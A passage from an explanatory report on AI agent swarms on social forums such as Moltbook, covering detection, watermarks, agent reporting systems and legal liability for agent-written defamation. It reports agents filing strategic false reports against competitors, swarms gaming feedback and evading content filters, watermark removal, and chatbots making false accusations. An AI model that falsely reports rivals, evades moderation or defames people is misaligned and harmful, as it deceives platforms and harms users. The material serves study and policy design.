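More than half of the 18,900 flagged accounts are ordinary. If only 0.1% of accounts belonged to swarms, the detector would flag 900 swarm accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong. If swarms made up 1% of accounts, as before, but the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the detector would flag 9,000 swarm accounts and only 990 ordinary ones. When swarms are rare, reducing false alarms improves the list of flagged accounts much more than catching the remaining 10% of swarm accounts would.

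A platform shouldn't delete accounts because of a single flag for coordinated activity. It could slow them down, ask for verification or have a person look at them. Wrong flags would fall mostly on people who do act together, such as protesters who share a slogan or fans who all post when a concert starts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such bursts are hard to tell from malicious coordination, and that operators can train AI swarms to imitate these bursts.

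On an agent forum, the comparison with chance is even less reliable. Thousands of independent OpenClaw agents run on the same half-hour schedule, start from the same default persona and use a handful of models, so they may well post similar comments at similar times without coordinating. A detector built for human users would probably flag many of them, so an agent forum needs to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary agents.

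### Labels, watermarks and ranking

A label gives readers information about a post without removing it. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would mark posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them. In their earlier text, the shield runs on the user's own device, so the platform doesn't learn what the user chooses to see. They also warn that, because the shields would pool users' feedback as an early warning, a swarm could send false reports to clear its own posts and blacklist its opponents. Wrong labels can also be used to discredit real users, who have no easy way to prove they aren't bots.

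A platform has to recognise machine-written text before it can label it. A watermark can help if the model's developer adds one. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model chooses more often from one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half. If 70% of the words in a 200-word text do, that is 140 words where chance predicts 100, give or take about 7, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a 20-word comment, 70% is only 14 words, and ordinary text reaches that about 6% of the time. Social media comments are often too short for this method. Rewording also weakens the watermark, and an operator who runs an open model can leave it out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

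Ranking affects far more readers than labels do, because few people see a post that the feed never shows them. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network, changing the ranking brought modest gains and often made other problems worse. Schroeder and colleagues recommend the narrower change of giving less weight to synthetic engagement. If 900 of a post's 1,000 likes come from suspected swarm accounts, the ranking would count little more than the other 100. This is gentler than a ban because a wrongly flagged user can still post, but it is harder to notice and so harder to appeal.

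### Removing the profit

Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to stop paying for content that malicious swarms have spread, and to publish audited figures on bot traffic. They argue that platforms have a reason to avoid this, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures their revenue depends on, so voluntary promises may not be enough. They suggest commercial penalties, such as removing noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that a badly designed mandate could become a political weapon against particular platforms.

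Ending payments would mostly deter operators who depend on advertising or revenue shares. It would do much less to deter a government or party that funds its own campaign, or a service like the one Anthropic found, whose clients paid the operator directly. In these cases, Schroeder and colleagues favour disrupting the market for fake engagement and influence campaigns.

Withholding revenue can't stop Moltbook's token posts either, because an outside program hands out the tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the site instead introduced a filter on 14 February, which cut crypto posts to 15.1% of the total, but after 25 February they were back at 53.1%. Operators had a reason to look for a way around the filter as long as posting earned tokens.

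### Agents that report one another

Agents could do some of the moderating. Some agents on Moltbook already complained about the token posts, though a complaint there carries no penalty for the poster. Feng and colleagues found 60 communities that discussed the posts without having received any, and agents complained in 30 of them.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when reports can get an agent removed. They simulated three settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Some bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, while others used a model trained on unrelated bad material, such as wrong medical advice and insecure code.

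At first, any report removed the agent it named. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had taught or told them to, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same models mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt think the agents were acting strategically, because removing any competitor helps a marketer, while a fishing agent benefits most from removing agents that take too many fish.

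They then compared four better rules. One had a small language model check each report, which almost always helped but did not penalize false reporters. Another also removed anyone whose report failed the check. This worked best in several settings where agents had instructions to abuse the system, but in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents sometimes make honest mistakes.

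The remaining two rules gave each agent a reputation:

reputation = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that proved valid and *f* is the number that proved false. A new agent's reputation starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporting agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the model checks the target once that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check.

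Under this formula, an agent can hide false reports among true ones. With ten of each, its reputation is 12/23, or 0.52. The last rule gives each false report more weight than the one before, by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). If *k* is 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 12/178, or 0.07, and it would take ten of its reports to trigger a check. This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent.

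This is good evidence that a reporting system needs to punish repeated false reports more than occasional mistakes, but weaker evidence about how well such a system would work on a real forum. The simulations ran for only 15 rounds, half of the agents were bad, and a language model decided who had broken the rules. Agents with ruined reputations also could not return under new names. Open registration would let them do this and start again at 2/3, so reputation only works if new accounts are hard to get.

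In July 2025, X announced a pilot that lets AI systems write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. People still rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A model can research and write notes faster than volunteers can, but if AI writers produce many more notes and the number of raters stays the same, each note gets less scrutiny. A swarm of AI accounts posing as raters from both sides could also get a false note published.

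### Counter-messages and a shared observatory

Schroeder and colleagues would also allow defensive agents to answer a manipulation campaign with accurate information, labelled as coming from an AI. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They would permit it only under independent oversight and only against verified manipulation. Otherwise the agents could drown out human conversation with more machine-written text.

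Platforms could test their detectors on simulated swarms before they face real ones. The simulation would copy a site's network and ranking and show which tactics the detector misses. The experiments on opinion spread showed that small changes in prompts can greatly change such simulations, so passing the test would show only that a detector works against the swarms its builders thought of.

The most ambitious proposal is an AI Influence Observatory to collect and share evidence. A campaign spread across five platforms may have too few accounts on any one of them to stand out, but combined records could reveal it. In their earlier text, Schroeder and colleagues proposed a UN-backed body, with state delegates on its board, that would rank incidents and issue warnings. The later version is a network of universities, charities and international institutions that would standardise evidence without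 imposing penalties. This makes the observatory harder for any government to control, but it would depend on platforms handing over data that may embarrass them. Sharing data could also harm ordinary users, because those wrongly flagged on one site could come under suspicion on others. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want the shared data to be narrow and privacy-preserving, and they want a process for handling false positives.

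### Rules on established platforms

Large platforms had rules on automation long before OpenClaw, but already had difficulty enforcing them. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), researchers created a harmless test bot and tried to run it on several sites. X banned automation outside its official API but took no action against the bot or its post. Mastodon's moderators did not notice an account that failed to identify itself as a bot. On Meta's Threads, the bot got through on its fourth account after a single phone check and then ran automatically. A single quiet bot is hard for any detector to catch. The test is also too old to show how these sites perform now, but it does show that a written rule is poor evidence of what a platform stops.

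Platforms' rules differ a good deal. Meta has required labels on realistic AI-made video and audio since 2024, but not on text. It lets agents post on Moltbook, which it owns, and DigitalToday reports that Moltbook's revised terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do. In May 2025, after the University of Zurich's experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users are human without learning their names. English Wikipedia requires a bot's operator to get approval before the bot edits. Since August 2025, its administrators have also been able to quickly delete articles that show clear signs of unreviewed LLM output.

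### Useful agents under the same rules

Checks that admit only people exclude every agent that is honest about being an AI, while a dishonest operator can try to borrow a person's credential. Such checks apparently kept the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier off several sites.

Other measures restrict useful agents less completely. Under Moltbook's limits for newcomers, an agent that discovered a skill stealing access keys could still post a warning, but could answer only 20 comments about it that day. Coordination detectors may do more damage, because 50 agents that find the same fault and warn others within minutes, in similar words and with the same link, look much like a swarm.

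Identifiers, owner verification and reputations let a useful agent keep posting, and it can earn more trust by building a record of accurate reports. Labels also allow this, unless the platform gives everything with a label a lower ranking. A platform can be strict about automation and still benefit from it. Wikipedia requires approval for bots, and approved bots have removed vandalism from its articles for years.

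## What the law requires and who answers for an agent

Suppose an agent writes a blog post falsely accusing a town councillor of taking a bribe from a builder. Agents on a forum repeat the accusation, and a large social platform recommends one of their posts to its human users. The councillor might have a claim against the operator, the companies behind the agent's software and model, the forum or the platform.

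Under the rules due to be in force in December 2026, disclosure laws may require a person or company responsible for an agent to tell readers that a machine wrote its post. Defamation law may also require a responsible person or company to pay damages if the post makes a false accusation. Labeling the post as machine-written would not make the accusation lawful. No court is known to have decided who is liable for a post that an agent published without its operator's approval.

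### The operator

Nobody can sue an agent, because it is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. The people or companies that design, deploy or control it may be liable instead, according to *When AI Speaks For Itself* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones.

In the United States, a public official such as the councillor has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Carelessness is not enough, so an operator who never reads the agent's posts may be harder to sue than one who reads every draft and lets a doubtful one through. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, and giving an unsupervised, combative agent a publishing tool might well be negligent. English law does not require proof of fault, but the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation.

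The operators whose agents repeated the accusation could also be liable, since repeating a libel traditionally counts as publishing it. But Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites and their users from liability for information somebody else provided. It would probably protect an operator whose agent copied the accusation word for word, but it is less certain to protect one whose agent added details.

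Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act adds a labelling duty. Since 2 August 2026, a "deployer" (anyone who uses an AI system professionally) has had to label AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. An accusation of bribery in local politics would qualify. The deployer needs no label if a person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the review must include fact-checking, so a spelling check or a review by another AI is not enough.

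A hobbyist has no such duty, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that individuals share on social media, so a large audience does not by itself make the use professional. The use would become professional if the hobbyist regularly earned money from the blog.

### The agent software and the model

Two other duties in Article 50 apply to the "provider", who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

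Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission applies this to social media bots and agents. It also expects an agent to disclose whom it acts for, which goes further than the Article's wording. A blog without comments may not count as interaction, but an agent's reply to a reader would.

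Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video. Under the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

Neither duty covers messages that pass only between machines, but the Commission exempts such messages from marking only if no person sees them. People can read Moltbook, so its posts don't seem to qualify for the exemption, even when they are written for other agents.

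The provider of an OpenClaw agent is harder to identify. Article 50 applies to free and open-source AI systems, but not to a software component that is not itself an AI system, or to a general-purpose model on its own. If OpenClaw is only a component, the operator who combines it with a model may be the only provider. The exemption for personal use would not help that operator, because it covers only deployers. A hobbyist could then have to mark text generated by a model that somebody else runs, which would be realistic only if the model's developer had already built in a mark.

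Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €30,000.

### Defamation cases against developers

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a US legal blog, counted nine US defamation claims over AI output by June 2026. Three cases show how far they have got:

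- **Walters v. OpenAI.** ChatGPT told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* gives two of its reasons: OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong, and it had not been negligent.
- **Starbuck v. Google.** The activist Robby Starbuck says Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in July 2026. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains, the claims only had to be conceivable at that stage.
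- **Keene v. Google.** James Keene says Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene now alleges that the false claims continued long after he had complained.

The rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Georgia court had examined evidence about OpenAI's precautions, while the Delaware judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. Those allegations include output from Google's own AI stating that it had shown the false statements to 2,843,917 users. Google objects that Starbuck calls the AI unreliable and then relies on its output. That objection is fair, but it belongs to a later stage of the case. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty with proving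 actual malice from a chatbot's alleged output about its maker.

In all three cases, the company that developed the model also ran the product that showed the text, but in the councillor's case, an operator's persona file, notes and instructions come between the developer and the post. A disclaimer in a chat window would do little to protect OpenAI or Google in that case, because readers of the blog would never see it.

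A German case is closer to the example. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted on X about the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. But xAI ran both the model and the account, so the court did not have to decide whether a developer or an independent operator was responsible.

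### What the forum owes

Moltbook changed its terms within days of Meta's purchase. The new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which relays a report by The Verge. DigitalToday reports that the terms also give agents no legal rights and don't guarantee that AI-generated content is reliable.

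These terms are a contract between Moltbook and its users. The councillor never agreed to them, so they can't take away any claim she has against the site. They may help her show that an operator had accepted responsibility, but a court would still have to find that the post met the legal test for defamation.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects a forum from liability for users' illegal posts, but the forum can lose that protection if it knows about a post and doesn't act quickly. The Act requires forums to provide a way to report illegal posts, but not to monitor everything. These rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

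In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the forum even after a complaint. The councillor could argue that Moltbook helped create the post, because it uses instruction files to tell agents when to visit and to encourage them to reply. But courts usually require the forum to have contributed to what makes the post unlawful, and a general instruction to join discussions is unlikely to be enough.

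### What the recommending platform owes

Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's AI-written posts is not a deployer and doesn't have to label them. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing labels and help users recognise AI-written content.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties under the DSA once the Commission designates them as very large. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and fundamental rights. Their assessments must consider how automated accounts could manipulate the service and how recommendations spread illegal content. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

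A recommender that repeatedly favoured false accusations from coordinated accounts could be a systemic risk, though one false post about a councillor normally would not be. Conversation between agents matters here only if it affects people, so a platform would have little reason to study it until it began to affect human users.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about who was verified. The fine was not for failing to control systemic risks. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. That case may clarify a platform's duties when its own AI posts, but it is less relevant to agents run by outsiders.

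US law gives the councillor less help. Section 230 has generally protected platforms from liability for recommending users' posts, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations could count as the company's own speech.

### Bot laws in the United States and labels in China

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive a person in California in order to sell something or influence a vote. A violation requires that the operator intend to mislead people about both the bot's artificial identity and the content of its message. The law would apply to the false accusation only if the operator was using the agent this way, for instance to defeat the councillor at the next election. The law places no duty on platforms.

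Later state laws mostly cover other situations. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a consumer clearly asks, and Maine prohibits the use in trade of chatbots that could mislead consumers into thinking they are human. California's rules for companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, cover systems built for social relationships. The state's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. None of these laws would normally cover a non-commercial accusation on a blog.

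China gives labelling duties to more parties. Under rules in force since September 2025, AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata, users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it, and platforms must check for both. If a platform finds signs of AI generation, it must mark the post as suspected AI content even if the user declared nothing. A Chinese platform could therefore have to label the accusation where a European one would not.

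| Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | Penalty | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | The system can interact directly with people | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Exempt if not meant to reach people |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider | The system generates text, images, audio or video | Same | Exempt only if no person sees them |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional deployer | Unreviewed AI text informs the public on matters of public interest | Same | Covered only if published to people |
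| DSA, systemic risk | Very large platforms | Designation by the Commission | Up to 6% of turnover | Covered through effects on people |
| California bot law | Person using the bot | Intent to deceive in order to sell or to influence a vote | Up to $2,500 per violation, through unfair-competition law | Not covered |
| China's labelling rules | AI services, platforms and users who publish | AI-generated content offered or published online | Set by other Chinese laws | No express exemption |

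### Why the duties are hard to enforce

The councillor first has to find the operator. US courts often require a plaintiff to show a plausible case before they order a website to identify an anonymous user. Knowing the operator's name would not prove who directed the post. The operator could blame the agent, or a stranger whose post manipulated it. Tech Policy Press notes that it is unclear who is accountable when an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions. Records on the operator's computer could show who directed the post, but the operator may have deleted them.

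Most agents registered on Moltbook have no verified owner, although a Meta executive described its registry as a place where agents are "tethered to human owners" in an internal post quoted by TechRound. A blog also doesn't have to belong to any registry.

The law is also harder to enforce across borders. The AI Act covers a deployer outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will read the text, but a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from an individual abroad. American courts refuse to enforce foreign libel judgments made under laws that protect speech less than US law does.

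The First Amendment limits what US states can require. It protects anonymous speech and many false political statements, and it restricts compelled disclosures. In 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. These limits help explain why California's bot law covers only a narrow kind of deception and does not apply to most of what agents post.

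When an agent runs on open software, regulators don't have the company they would normally approach. Anyone can copy OpenClaw, pair it with an open model and delete the instruction to disclose that it is an AI. The original developers can't recall those copies.

### Operator, developer or both

The best argument for holding operators liable is that they control the agent, since they set it up and can require approval before it publishes anything. AMLEGALS, a law firm, argues that an agent's owner is its principal and answers for it as an employer answers for an employee. That result may be right, but the comparison is doubtful because US agency law treats a program as a tool rather than an agent. The councillor would therefore generally still have to prove the operator's own fault. Operators may also be impossible to find or unable to pay.

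Developers are easier to find, and one change to a model can prevent the same harm across thousands of agents. If they have to pay for a recurring error, they also have the strongest incentive to fix it. But a developer can't foresee every persona file or check every accusation, and if every mistake led to a lawsuit, models might refuse to discuss real wrongdoing. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not damage to reputation, so they would not help the councillor.

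Shared liability is meant to match each party's responsibility to what it could have prevented, but it is hard to decide who should pay the operator's share when nobody can find the operator. Suppose a court awards the councillor €100,000 and finds the missing operator 70% responsible and the developer 30%. If each party owes only its own share, she receives €30,000. If the court can make either party pay the full amount, she receives €100,000, but the developer pays €70,000 of that for the operator's conduct.

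Shared liability best fits the way agents work, provided it depends on what each party knew and controlled. An operator who lets an agent publish unsupervised has taken an avoidable risk. A developer's defense is weaker if its model keeps repeating a falsehood after a complaint, as Keene alleges, and a platform's is weaker if it keeps recommending one. Courts have yet to test this division in a case involving an independent operator's agent. The nearest ruling outside defamation is Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The ruling supports holding a business liable for a chatbot it offers to customers, but Air Canada was easy to identify and the customer had relied directly on the chatbot's answer.
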